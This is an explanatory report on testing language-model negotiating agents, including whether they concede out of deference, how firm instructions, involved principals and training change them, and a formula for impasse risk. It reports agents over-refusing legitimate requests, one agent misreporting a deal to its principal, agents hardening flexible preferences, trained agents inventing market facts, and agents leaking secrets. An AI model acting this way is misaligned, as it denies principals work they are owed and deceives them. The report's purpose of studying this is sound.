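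The demand alone is enough to produce most of the concessions. When the evaluator removes the arguments from the message and leaves only the demand for 70/30, B's agent still accepts in 78 of 100 runs. When the evaluator just asks the agent to restate its proposal, it lowers its own share to 30 in only 4.

When the model reads A's argument from a neutral source, as an unsigned paragraph, it names 30 as B's fair share in 14 of 100 answers, compared with 10 of 100 before reading it. The argument has little effect when there is no counterparty to please.

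As compensation, A's agent offers to do the paperwork, which would have cost firm B 2. This makes the deal worth 32 to B, still far less than 50. Without the offer, B's agent accepts 70/30 in 82 runs, almost as often as before.

In 72 of the 84 runs that ended in a deal, B's agent says, when asked privately afterward, that 50 would have been fair. It also correctly states that firm B will receive 30, so it hasn't misunderstood the terms.

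Finally, the evaluator tells B's agent that A would accept 50/50 rather than lose the deal. The agent still accepts 70/30 in 75 of 100 runs, so prudence is an unlikely explanation. Deference best explains most of these concessions, and the conflict would probably return if firm B made its agent hold out.

Other results would have led to a different diagnosis. If the bare demand had worked in only 10 runs and the model had called 30 fair in 80 answers after reading the unsigned paragraph, the argument would have been the main cause. If B's agent had dropped to 30 just as often when nobody objected, the evaluator should have suspected poor bargaining.

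### Models that change their answer but keep the premise

The best evidence that a model can give in without being persuaded comes from questions of fact. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, used statements that take two steps to complete, such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". The model has to work out the premise, that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions, and then that the capital is Madrid. The model first completed the statement alone. Three scripted agents then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, before the model answered again. The experiment used only facts that the model had shown it could recall.

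Qwen3.5-4B switched to the wrong answer in 8% of cases, Gemma 4 E4B in 25%, Qwen3.6-27B in 39% and Llama 3.1 8B in 90%. All four are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and examine their internal workings.

Ni and Zou looked for the original premise in each model's internal state at the moment it began its second answer. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates this state into the words the model is likely to produce. The score is how often the premise appeared among the 100 highest-ranked word pieces, out of more than 128,000, minus how often an unrelated place appeared there. A score of 0 means both appeared equally often.

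Ni and Zou then repeated the experiment but hid the model's first answer from it. The premise scores in the table cover only cases in which the model gave in.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score, first answer visible | Premise score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
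| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Three of the four models often still represented the original premise while stating the majority's answer when their first answer was visible, and all four did when it was hidden. The models can't have copied the premise from an answer they couldn't see, so they must have worked it out again from the question.

Ni and Zou also tried pushing the models' internal state toward the original premise. At the best setting, this brought back the original answer in 41% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 19% for the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed somewhere unrelated. The premise was therefore still usable in the Qwen models. The method didn't work for Gemma or Llama, where the evidence shows only that the premise was present.

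Ni and Zou stress that a model can represent a premise without believing it. Models that gave in also represented the premise behind the majority's answer, though only marginally in Llama's case. A low score doesn't prove that a model has abandoned its premise. When a coordinator told the models what to answer, three of them almost stopped representing their original premise, though nobody had tried to persuade them.

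The experiment provides no direct evidence about fairness norms. Every question had a correct answer, and the models weren't representing anyone. A place name is also much easier to look for inside a model than a principle such as equal shares, which may not correspond to any single word. The social pressure differed from that in most negotiations, which have only one counterparty. When the models faced one scripted agent instead of three, they gave in 0 to 10% of the time. For bargaining, the study supports the narrow but important point that a changed statement is weak evidence of a changed view.

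It also suggests two things to control in a bargaining test. The first is how much of its own history the agent can see. Qwen3.5-4B held out far more often when it could see its first answer, so an agent might concede more if its software trims old messages, including its opening demand. The test should handle old messages as the deployed system does. The second is which part of the agent's reasoning the counterparty disputes. Three of the four models rarely gave in when the scripted agents accepted the premise and disputed only the last step. In all four, stating a wrong premise outright worked at least as well as giving a wrong answer. A's agent might therefore get further by arguing that equal shares are the wrong principle than by insisting on 70, so a test should include both approaches.

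### Does sycophancy explain why agents converge?

Yao and colleagues argue in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* that sycophancy is a main reason debates between models fail. They use *disagreement collapse* to mean a debate that fails to settle on a correct answer one agent already had. This happened in 27 to 52% of disputes with three debaters and no judge, less often than with two debaters. The measure also includes unresolved debates, so an evaluator who adapts it to bargaining should count capitulation and impasse separately.

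Yao and colleagues also measured how often each agent dropped a correct answer during a disagreement. Across the debates on commonsense questions, this rate correlated with a sycophancy score at 0.902. However, another model, GPT-5 mini, assigned the score by reading the debates, with instructions to count switching to another agent's answer without independent reasoning as sycophantic. The two measures therefore partly count the same events. An agent that copied others because it couldn't solve the problem would score highly on both.

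Prompts that set each agent's agreeableness on a scale from 1 to 8 give better evidence of cause and effect. Two copies of Qwen3-32B did worst on the commonsense questions when both were highly agreeable. A mixed pair of Qwen and Llama 3.3 70B did best when both were independent. But accuracy varied little across all combinations of settings, from 82.0 to 83.9% for the two copies and from 79.0 to 82.1% for the mixed pair.

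*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations between models converged even when sycophancy was weakened. Three copies of a model talked for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no assigned topic. They kept using new words, but what they wrote stayed within a narrow range of meaning. The researchers then altered the internal state of Llama 3 8B along a direction associated with sycophancy. This cut its measured tendency to comply by 58%, but the conversations converged as before. A single model that read only its own earlier text showed a similar pattern, so the convergence may not require another agent. Kong and colleagues suggest that models repeat and reinforce whatever already dominates the conversation.

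The two studies measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Kong and colleagues compared the overall meaning of texts, but didn't check whether one agent had accepted another's claim. The agents of firms A and B could write increasingly similar messages while one still asked for 70 and the other for 50. Each steering condition also had only three runs, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, an evaluator shouldn't treat convergence as proof of sycophancy. In a long negotiation, some movement may come from the accumulating text, so it makes sense to put the scripted objection early and compare the result with a version in which nobody objects.

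### Is assistant tuning the cause?

If training after pretraining makes agents concede, a developer might be able to reverse that tendency with different training. The most direct way to test whether it does would be to present the same demand, without any supporting argument, to the pretrained and assistant-tuned versions of one model. Existing studies of bargaining provide less direct evidence.

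*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports the largest comparison. It tested 120 pairs of models, each a *base model*, which has had only pretraining, and its assistant-tuned version, on predicting more than 10,000 decisions that people had made in games. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value each round, and the models predicted whether a person would accept. The base model's predictions correlated more strongly with people's choices in 75 of the 79 usable pairs, and in 25 of 26 pairs in a game about haggling over a price.

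The result reversed in the opening round, before the players had any shared history. In that round of the bargaining game, the assistant-tuned model did better in 61 of 93 pairs. The researchers conclude that later training pulls models toward behaviour that people approve of, and away from the retaliation and reciprocity that develop over several rounds. The base models kept their advantage when both versions received identical prompts, so the prompt format doesn't explain it.

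This supports the idea that tuning changes how models understand bargaining, but it isn't evidence that tuned models concede more, because the models were predicting other people's decisions rather than bargaining for anyone. The correlation also can't show whether they predicted too much agreement, because adding 10 points to every predicted chance of acceptance would leave it unchanged.

Other work attributes fairness in bargaining to pretraining. Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, credits this finding to *Evaluating Negotiation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), which used the ultimatum game and an open-ended bargaining game. Singh's one-sentence summary mentions no comparison between base and tuned models, so it is weak evidence. Araujo and Uhlig similarly suggest that models may make human-like offers because people wrote most of their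 training text. That would explain where a model's fairness norm comes from, but not why the model abandons it when someone objects. The norm and the yielding could easily have different origins, since the multiple-choice research on training stages linked yielding to objections mainly to later training.

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) more directly attributes GPT-4o's concessions to training on human feedback. It infers this from ultimatum games in which GPT-4o often accepted a greedy proposer's terms and rewording the prompts made little difference. The stable results suggest that the prompt's wording isn't responsible, but pretraining or supervised fine-tuning could produce equally stable behaviour.

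Prompting an agent to be agreeable can make it concede more. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026), an agent playing a buyer demanded a refund from another agent that wanted a negative review taken down. A buyer prompted to be kind, cooperative and trusting had given up more than 40% of the refund by the final turns. One prompted to be critical, suspicious and hostile gave up less than 10% for most of the conversation. The agreeable buyer reached a deal in 20% of negotiations and the disagreeable one in none. In a cooperative task where two agents had to agree on a ranking of five artworks, agreeable agents succeeded 90% of the time and disagreeable ones 70%.

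All the agreement rates are multiples of 10%, as they would be with ten conversations per condition, so the difference between 20% and 0% could be two deals. The measure of concession counts only the refund, although the agents were also negotiating over the review and an apology. A buyer that accepted less money in return for an apology would look as if it had given in, which is why the check for compensation is needed. Because the agreeableness came from a prompt, the experiment can't show that training produces the same effect.

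An evaluator can test this directly by running the pressure test on the base and assistant-tuned versions of an open-weight model. The base model needs a prompt that ends partway through a structured answer, so that the next word has to be "accept" or "reject". In the study of 120 pairs, base models seldom produced a usable decision without such a prompt. If only the tuned version yields to a bare demand, assistant tuning is the likely cause.

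### How far to trust a private answer

The agent may also defer to the person who asks the private question after the deal. If an evaluator asks, "Was 70/30 fair?", an agreeable model may say yes for the same reason it accepted the deal. If the question implies that the agent gave away too much, the same model may say that 50/50 would have been fairer. Asking the agent to name a fair split, without suggesting one, avoids some of this problem. The evaluator can also measure the problem by telling one group of agents that the deal looks fair and another that it looks too generous before asking for their views. If the answers follow these remarks, they are weak evidence of what the model considers fair.

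The agent's own words in the transcript can also affect its answer. Batra and colleagues relabeled another agent's response as the reader's own earlier opinion, without changing the text. This raised the reader's odds of preferring that response by a factor of about 2 to 4, depending on the model, while moving the response elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. After a deal, the transcript contains the agent's own statement that 70/30 sounds reasonable. The agent may repeat this view because it appears to be its own, and the evaluator could mistake a capitulation for persuasion.

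Evaluators can test whether the counterparty's argument changed the agent's answer by showing the transcript to a fresh copy of the model and asking which division is fair. They present the transcript as a record of talks between two other parties and remove the final acceptance, so the fresh copy sees the argument but has no commitment to the deal. If the original agent names 70/30 and the fresh copy names 50/50, the argument probably wasn't what changed the original agent's answer. Starting a new conversation without the transcript is a weaker test, because the model hasn't seen the argument and will probably repeat the answer it gave before the talks.

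The agent's explanation of why it conceded is even less reliable. Batra and colleagues made models answer immediately after reading other agents' messages, before writing any reasoning. Of the answers that changed during debate, 65% had already reached their new value at this point for Qwen3.5-9B, 52% for Llama 3.1 8B and 49% for Gemma 4 E4B. When models changed an answer without reading anyone else's, the figures were 22%, 35% and 13%. So the models often wrote their reasons after the decision. A model may still have been persuaded by the argument it read, but a well-reasoned explanation doesn't prove that it was.

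Looking inside the model isn't yet a dependable alternative. Before searching for premises, Ni and Zou tried to read the model's preferred answer directly. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell the model which answer to report regardless of its own, so they knew the two differed. In 1,000 cases, the method never ranked the model's own answer first, so it would have missed every concealed disagreement, including those the researchers had created.

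The agent's behaviour in a similar case can provide a further check. After the deal, the evaluator asks the same agent to divide a surplus between two unrelated firms, C and D, where C did 70% of the work. The agent has no stake in the result, and nobody has proposed a split. If A's argument persuaded the agent, it should give C about 70%. If it splits the surplus equally, it probably accepted 70/30 in the negotiation without changing its fairness norm.

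## Testing the same models as firm representatives

Testing two models with their ordinary settings shows only how they bargain with those settings. A company will usually change something before it uses a model to negotiate. It may tell the model what to hold out for, have an employee follow the talks, or choose a version that the developer has trained to negotiate. Any of these changes could stop the model from yielding, so the deal rate may differ from the one in the original test.

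The evaluator should therefore rerun every negotiation with the same scenario and models, but with the agents set up as their principals would deploy them. If the agents of firms A and B now deadlock, their fairness norms may conflict. But the new set-up may also have made the agents suspicious, secretive or unwilling to compromise, and such agents can deadlock even when they agree about what is fair. The evaluator needs to know what else changes when a principal makes an agent hold firm.

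### Firm instructions

A principal can make an agent firmer by rewriting its prompt. But an agent that is never allowed to concede will often deadlock, whatever its fairness norms. Liu tested a simple programmed agent that never conceded. The counterparty, also a program, would break off the talks if, from the fifth turn on, the agent made two proposals in a row that were far beyond anything the counterparty could accept. It did so in 97% of scenarios, although a deal within the principal's limits was possible in 90% of them. Neither program had a fairness norm, so disagreement about fairness could not have caused these deadlocks.

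Some realistic instructions are almost as rigid. In one task from Li and Shi's test, PrincipalBench, a product manager requires a software vendor to replace its access tokens every 30 days. The vendor offers 60, and the manager's agent may not accept that even as a three-month trial. If the vendor's agent had equally strict orders to stay at 60, a deadlock would show only that the orders were incompatible.

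The evaluator should therefore write instructions that are firm but leave room for a deal. B's agent could be told to hold out for 50 and not to concede just because the other side repeats its demand or sets a deadline. It could accept less in return for a similar concession, something else of value to firm B, or new facts that change the case, but it would refuse anything below 20. If A's agent has matching instructions to hold out for 70, the agents could still agree on any split that gives each firm at least 20, so a deadlock would mean they failed to reach a deal that their instructions allowed.

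In Li and Shi's account, an agent can capitulate to an ultimatum, false urgency or simple repetition. They treat leaking the principal's secrets as a separate failure, but the two can occur together. In the full version of their used-car exchange, the buyer asks for the lowest price the owner would take, and the owner's agent reveals her secret minimum. In its second reply, the agent gives in to an offer below that minimum and adds that the owner is "pretty motivated", which weakens her position in any further talks.

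A principal can lose as much from a leak of private information as from a concession. Liu also programmed an agent that kept its principal's secrets and captured 70% of the available surplus on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the principal's walk-away point, that share fell to zero, because the scripted counterparty then offered exactly that amount and held to it. Liu made this counterparty harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit such information. Even so, instructions to hold a position should also include keeping the walk-away point private.

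How well firm instructions work depends on the model. Microsoft's defensive prompting helped GPT-5.4 but hardly changed GPT-4.1. Li and Shi gave 13 models a more elaborate loyalty prompt with seven rules. They described the counterparty as an adversarial stranger whose claims the agent can't verify, and told the agent to keep private information private, make offers strictly inside the principal's limits, and hold its stated positions when the other side repeats itself or appeals to what a reasonable person would do.

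The models ran 36 tasks with and without this prompt. A run counted as a failure if the agent leaked a secret, acted against its principal, or refused a legitimate request, among other things. The models fell into two main groups:

| | Selective models | Over-refusing models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 9 | 3 |
| Runs with any failure | 5.5–19.5% | 53.6–75.3% |
| Runs in which the agent refused a legitimate request | 14% | 67% |
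| Runs in which the agent leaked a secret | 12% | 3% |

The over-refusing models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5-27B. GLM-4.6 fell between the groups, failing in 46% of runs. The over-refusing models already failed often without the loyalty prompt, and the prompt tended to make them fail more. In one set of runs, it raised GPT-5 mini's failure rate from 44% to 76%, while Qwen3-32B's fell from 25% to 12%. These rates cover many tasks besides bargaining, such as drafting emails and protecting a witness's identity, so they don't measure how much the prompt reduced concessions.

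An over-refusing agent can look firm in a bargaining test because it concedes nothing. It may also cause deadlock by declining to discuss terms its principal would gladly discuss. To detect over-refusal, the evaluator can include a few harmless questions in the counterparty's script, such as when firm B would like to be paid, and check that the agent answers them.

The loyalty prompt also changes how an agent treats arguments. Suppose A's agent says that firm A did 70% of the work, which is true and relevant. The other agent may ignore this if it regards every claim as a tactic. Two agents with this prompt might therefore deadlock out of distrust even if they shared a fairness norm. An evaluator who wants to reveal a conflict of norms should tell the agents to resist pressure but consider evidence.

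Li and Shi argue that reducing leaking tends to increase over-refusing, and vice versa. They tried to escape this trade-off by training small models in several ways, including repeated rounds of imitating a larger model that had the loyalty prompt, reinforcement learning, and four times as much training data. No version had low rates of both leaking and over-refusing. They conclude that the limit is structural, but their evidence shows only that these methods failed.

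Liu's careful agent is some evidence against a structural limit. It reached the correct outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality in 92% of scenarios. However, Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios were built, and it didn't have to hold a free conversation. Liu tested remedies on only one language model, and neither prompting nor a guard written in code helped much.

PrincipalBench's first author, Bojie Li, works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills and handle disputes by phone. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the claim that ordinary assistants make poor representatives.

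### A principal who stays involved

A principal can follow the talks and advise the agent along the way instead of giving all its instructions in advance. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, isolated the effect of this involvement with a framework called PRESENT. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek each played seven bargaining games 100 times with the principal present and 100 times with the principal absent, for 11,200 runs. When the principal was absent, the agent had the principal's goals in its prompt and worked alone. When the principal was present, the agent asked for guidance before the talks, could ask questions during them and needed approval for the final deal. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the principal. The counterparty's agent was always a copy of the model under test, working alone.

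Payouts to the side with a principal rose by an average of 13.7 points, on a scale where 100 is the highest average payout that either side reached in the same game. The gain was largest in two games with a single issue, at 35.8 points in a sale and 25.9 in a split of $100. Payouts did not rise significantly in the two games about dividing several kinds of items, where players also benefit from finding good trades.

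The agents also bargained more firmly. They made smaller concessions in six of the seven games and spread them over more offers, 5.0 per negotiation instead of 2.9. Because firm agents make more offers, a test that stops after ten turns might record a deadlock while they are still moving toward each other. PRESENT allowed up to 40 turns. The evaluator should give default and firm agents the same generous limit and record how far apart they were when they reached it.

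Pan and colleagues tried two weaker forms of the principal's involvement to find out which part mattered. In one, the principal gave normal advice before the talks and afterwards only replied, "I'll leave it to you." In the other, the principal only passed on its goals at the start and approved whatever the agent brought back. The table also shows how often agents misbehaved, for example by misreporting an offer or inventing a deadline.

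| Principal's involvement | Change in payout (points) | Runs with misbehaviour toward the principal | Runs with misbehaviour toward the counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3 | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Advice before the talks only | +7.0 | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Full | +13.7 | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The principal's advice, which included tactics as well as goals, raised the agents' payouts. In one published transcript, the principal tells the agent to open with a strong but negotiable proposal and says which item to give up first. A passive principal brought no gain, so the agents weren't bargaining harder merely because someone was there. The principal's right to veto a deal seems to have mattered little. In a smaller experiment with four of the models, the gain was 22.5 points without the veto and 24.0 with it.

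The effect of the advice depends on which model gives it. In the game about splitting $100, the average gain for three agent models was 24.9 points when GPT-5.6 Terra played the principal and 10.8 when Claude Sonnet 5 did. An evaluator who uses a simulated principal should keep the principal's advice the same across runs, or differences in the outcome may come from differences in the quality of the advice. Real principals may also behave differently from either model.

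When a principal is involved, the agent can also make a dispute look harder to settle than it is. Pan and colleagues looked for *preference hardening*, where the agent presents the principal's flexible wish to the other side as a fixed limit. It occurred in 17.35% of runs with a principal and 2.92% of runs without. In one case, the principal described a target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the counterparty that it was non-negotiable. Hardening was only weakly related to payouts, so it wasn't a reliable way to get better terms.

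If both agents present their principals' preferences as firm limits, they could deadlock over a difference that the principals would have split. Suppose firm A says it would like 70 but could accept 60, firm B says it would like 50 but could accept 40, and each agent calls its firm's higher figure final. The firms would have accepted 60/40, so their agents caused the deadlock. The evaluator should compare what each agent said about its principal's limits with what the principal said, and count such deadlocks separately.

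Some agents conceded even when their principal was involved, and then misled the principal about it. In another transcript, the principal told its agent to offer $42 and accept $43 only if the other side refused. The agent accepted $43 without offering $42, then reported that the other side had "held firm at $43". The principal approved the deal. An evaluator who read only the principal's side of the conversation would have thought the agent had followed its instructions.

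PRESENT doesn't show whether firmness causes deadlocks, because Pan and colleagues don't report how often each condition ended in agreement. They score a failed negotiation as 0 points in six games and 5 in the seventh, then average it with the rest, so the average can rise even when deadlocks become more common.

In a contract negotiation where only hourly rates between $100 and $105 suited both sides, Claude Sonnet 5's payout fell by 22.9 points when it represented a principal. The drop may reflect lost deals, but worse terms could also explain it, and the averages can't show which.

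### Training an agent to bargain

A developer can also train a model to put its principal first. Hua and colleagues did this for Qwen3-4B with SocialRL, a method that uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model plays many negotiations and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score depended only on how the talks ended and what the model obtained for its principal. For the two price-bargaining games, the model first learned by imitating example negotiations.

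After training, the model opened with more demanding offers and conceded more slowly. In the Craigslist negotiations, on a scale where 0 is the buyer's target price and 1 is the listed price, its first four offers averaged −1.48, −0.73, −0.22 and 0.01. It took four offers to reach the untrained model's opening price. The untrained model had paid full price for the $275 item with a target of $209. For the same item, the trained model offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250 and settled at $190.

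In games with several issues, the trained model conceded more selectively. In one game about camping supplies, the untrained model asked for all three packages of food and dropped to one after a single rejection. The trained model would insist on at least two and concede mainly on the items its principal valued least. But the dispute between firms A and B has only one issue, so an agent that has learned to protect its main interest by conceding on other issues could not do so there.

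Hua and colleagues report deal rates for two of their six games, and the effect of training differed between the two games. The earlier versions in this comparison already had some training, one by imitation and the other on a different game.

| Game | Deals before reinforcement learning on this game | Deals after |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Arranging a meeting | 92% | 74% |

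In the book-and-hat game, a model can therefore become a better advocate and fail less often. In some negotiations, the counterparty walked away after the untrained model had repeated nearly the same proposal several times. The trained model was more likely to make a new proposal or accept a good one. The version trained by imitation used firm language in 23% of its messages, and reinforcement learning reduced this to 2% while making failure rarer. Perhaps the model learned that calling an offer final put deals at risk, although the experiment didn't test this.

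In the meeting task, the trained model mostly stopped accepting bad times, but it also failed more often to arrange any meeting. A run scores zero if it ends without a meeting or with one at the principal's least favorite available time. Before training on this task, 63% of runs scored zero and 8% ended without a meeting, so 55% ended with a meeting at the least favorite time. After training, 35% scored zero and 26% ended without a meeting, so only 9% ended with a meeting at that time.

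Those failures arose from opposed preferences, and nothing in the task shows that the two sides disagreed about fairness. For the games about price, which most resemble the dispute between A and B, the results give only a lower limit on how often the two sides reached a deal. The trained buyer in the marketplace game averaged 0.838 on a scale where no deal scores 0 and the best possible deal scores 1, so it must have reached a deal at least 83.8% of the time.

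Training can also change what an agent demands as its fair share. In the games about dividing items, Hua and colleagues built a fairness standard into the score. The standard was the most value the agent could get from an efficient division in which neither player would prefer the other's bundle. The score rose most steeply around that standard. If the standard was 0.6 of the maximum value, increasing the agent's value from 0.5 to 0.6 of the maximum added about 0.15 to the score, while increasing it from 0.9 to 1 added about 0.08.

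Two agents trained on this score could clash even under the same fairness standard. Suppose agents A and B are dividing a book, a hat and a ball. A values them at 5, 3 and 2 points, and B values them at 2, 3 and 5. If A takes the book and B takes the ball, either can have the hat without the other preferring to swap bundles. Each agent's best fair division includes the hat and gives that agent 8 points, so the training encourages both to hold out for it. An evaluator should repeat the private fairness questions after this training, since the original model's answers may no longer apply.

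Training may also make a model less honest. After learning by imitation, the Craigslist buyer referred to market prices or comparable products in 29.6% of its messages, up from 3.7%. The game supplied no such information, so the model made some of it up. Li and Shi cite a similar problem in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which says that training the previous version in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic removed that training, and the new model was more honest but worse at negotiating good deals. An invented fact can win a concession or destroy the other side's trust, so the evaluator should check each agent's factual claims against the scenario.

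### Four combinations of default and firm agents

To see whether firmness brings a hidden conflict into the open, the evaluator runs the same negotiation in four combinations:

| | B's agent has default settings | B's agent is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent has default settings** | The original test, which shows how often the agents reach a deal and which one gives way | Shows whether A's agent surrenders to a firm counterparty |
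| **A's agent is firm** | Shows whether B's agent surrenders to a firm counterparty | Shows whether the agents can settle when neither yields to pressure |

If only one agent is made firm, the other will usually give in rather than let the talks deadlock. If B's agent already gives in to a mild objection, a firmer A will get 70/30 at least as easily, and the deal rate will stay high. The results from PRESENT fit this pattern. In the game about splitting $100, one side can gain only if the other side gets less or if more talks end in a deal. The side with a principal gained a lot, so this was probably mostly because the agent working alone got less.

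The four combinations need a control, because firmness can cause deadlocks even when fairness norms don't conflict. If the two models have different norms, the evaluator can swap their roles, as in the earlier tests, so that each model's norm favors the other side. If the firm instructions state the norm, the evaluator should swap that part of the instructions too.

With 100 runs of each combination, the invented results might look like this:

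| A's agent | B's agent | Deadlocks when norms conflict | Deadlocks after trading places | Most common deal when norms conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | 2 | 1 | 70/30 |
| Firm | Default | 5 | 2 | 70/30 |
| Default | Firm | 6 | 3 | 50/50 |
| Firm | Firm | 61 | 9 | 60/40 |

In the first three rows, one agent gives way and nearly every negotiation ends in a deal. The third row also shows that A's agent is no firmer than B's by default, since it accepts 50/50 as soon as B's agent holds out. The conflict is visible only in the last row. The 9 deadlocks after trading places come from firmness itself, such as distrust or hardened preferences. The other 52 probably come from the clash of norms. Estimating the risk of impasse in deployment requires a further calculation.

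Two agents set up to be firm may still reach a deal in nearly every run, possibly because the set-up failed to make them firm. To check, the evaluator can have a scripted counterparty repeat a demand for 70/30 without giving reasons and see whether B's agent still accepts. If B's agent holds out against the script but settles with A's agent at 60/40 after both have made concessions, the two can resolve their disagreement by compromise. A high deal rate between such agents is much better evidence of that ability than the original deal rate.

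If deadlocks are already common when only one agent is firm, the other agent is less compliant than the original deals suggested. Those deals may have depended on an argument or concession that the firm agent no longer offers. Comparing the transcripts should show which messages are missing.

None of the published experiments described here gives results for two firm agents with known, conflicting norms. Pan and colleagues ran 600 negotiations over the split of $100 with a principal on each side, but only to choose which model should play the principal, and they don't report how many ended in a deal. In one published transcript with two principals, the agents start with an offer of $0 and a demand for $95. By the twelfth turn, they have moved to $15 and $55 and are still making concessions, but they remain $40 apart. Each run also paired two copies of the same model, and the game gives neither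 side a special claim to more than half, so even a deadlock would have been weak evidence of a clash of norms.

Hua and colleagues do not report any negotiations between two trained agents either. The claim that firm representation turns hidden conflicts into deadlocks is therefore still a prediction for language models, and its main support comes from the simulated games with simpler programs.

An evaluator who can do more runs should repeat the four combinations with different ways of making the agents firm. If two agents deadlock with the loyalty prompt but settle when involved principals advise them, distrust is a likely cause. If they deadlock whether instructions, involved principals or training made them firm, but rarely deadlock after trading places, a conflict between their norms is the better explanation.

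## Estimating the risk of impasse from the results

An evaluator who knows how often two agents' fairness norms conflict and how readily each agent gives way can use a short calculation to estimate how often they will deadlock. The same calculation shows why a high deal rate between two default models is weak evidence that they agree about fairness.

### A simple formula

Talks deadlock over fairness only if the agents' demands conflict and neither agent gives way. If d is the conflict rate, qA and qB are the two agents' concession probabilities, and the two sides concede independently of each other, then:

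impasse rate = d × (1 − qA) × (1 − qB)

The table uses invented numbers. A default agent gives way in 90% of conflicts (q = 0.9) and a firm one in 20% (q = 0.2).

| Agents | Impasse rate if d = 0.6 | Impasse rate if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both default | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| One default, one firm | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Both firm | 38.4% | 6.4% |

In 200 games between default agents, the evaluator should expect about 1.2 deadlocks if d is 0.6 and 0.2 if d is 0.1. The chance of seeing no deadlocks is 30% if d is 0.6 and 82% if d is 0.1, so even if all 200 games end in a deal, the agents' norms may still conflict most of the time. In 200 games between firm agents, the expected numbers are about 77 and 13, which are easy to tell apart.

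Running more default games would not solve the problem, because the deal rate depends only on the product of the three terms. A pair with d = 0.15 and q = 0.8 on both sides also deadlocks 0.6% of the time. If firm representation lowered q to 0.2 on both sides, that pair would deadlock in 9.6% of talks, compared with 38.4% for the pair with d = 0.6. The evaluator has to measure d separately, by asking each model privately for its judgment of what is fair.

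The risk in deployment also depends on how many principals make their agents firm. Suppose d is 0.6 and agents meet at random. If 10% are firm, about 1.7% of talks deadlock. The rate rises to 12% when half are firm and 32% when 90% are. Early deployments could thus look reassuring because few principals had told their agents to hold out.

### Measuring q for the formula

Ordinary talks between two agents can give a misleading value of q, because one agent's acceptance ends the talks before the other has shown whether it would have yielded. Suppose each agent would yield in 90% of conflicts, and B's agent always gets the first chance to do so. In 100 such talks, B's agent yields in 90, A's agent yields in 9 of the remaining 10, and one ends in deadlock. Counting concessions would give q = 0.9 for B's agent but only 0.09 for A's, and the formula would then predict about 9 deadlocks instead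 of 1.

To estimate the risk of impasse, the evaluator should measure each agent against a scripted counterparty that states its demand and never changes it. The count from ordinary talks still describes who conceded in those talks.

A scripted counterparty creates a different problem for agents that compromise only when the other side does. Such an agent never yields to the script, so its q is 0, and the formula predicts that two of them will deadlock whenever their demands conflict. In fact, they might settle at 60/40 every time. Results from testing two firm agents against each other should therefore take precedence over the formula's prediction, and a large discrepancy is worth investigating.

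An average q can also understate the risk of impasse. Suppose both agents always give way in half of the scenarios and give way 80% of the time in the other half. Both have an average q of 0.9, but they deadlock in 2% of conflicts, twice the 1% that the average implies. The evaluator should apply the formula to each scenario and then average the results.

Finally, talks can fail for reasons other than fairness, such as distrust or bad arithmetic. If b is the chance of such a failure, then:

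impasse rate = b + (1 − b) × d × (1 − qA) × (1 − qB)

Researchers can estimate b from the control in which the agents trade places, so that their norms no longer conflict. If 9% of firm pairs deadlock in that control, a predicted impasse rate of 38.4% rises to about 44%.

### Whether the two sides concede independently

TERMS-Bench, the price-negotiation test of 13 models, offers some support for treating q as a stable trait of an agent. Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five bargaining styles, such as opening high and holding, opening high and then conceding, and mostly accepting. No model changed style when they varied the counterparty's behaviour from candid to adversarial. But the counterparty was always a program, so the test could not show how two language models influence each other.

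The formula does not account for the fact that one agent's concession can make the other more demanding. In *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), two agents divided road space between autonomous and human-driven vehicles, in what appear to be the same 1,080 traffic trials discussed earlier. In one trial, the agent for autonomous vehicles lowered its claim from 85% of the road to 65% over five rounds, while the other agent raised its claim from 30% to 50%, so the claims totaled 115% in every round.

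More capable agents might react to each other before the talks start. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes agents that commit in advance to a procedure that takes the other's procedure into account. For example, an agent could demand everything if it can prove that the other will eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half. A higher q for one agent then raises the other's demand, and therefore d. The model concerns advanced systems that can verify each other's commitments, but a simple agent could also learn from past deals which counterparties yield.

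The traffic experiment also allows a rough numerical check. Zhou and colleagues told some agents to get as much road as possible and others to find a division fair to both sides. They ran 135 trials of each combination, all with the same background information about traffic.

| Agent for autonomous vehicles | Agent for human-driven vehicles | Trials without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 92 (68.1%) |
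| Aggressive | Fair | 61 (45.2%) |
| Fair | Aggressive | 22 (16.3%) |
| Fair | Fair | 1 (0.7%) |

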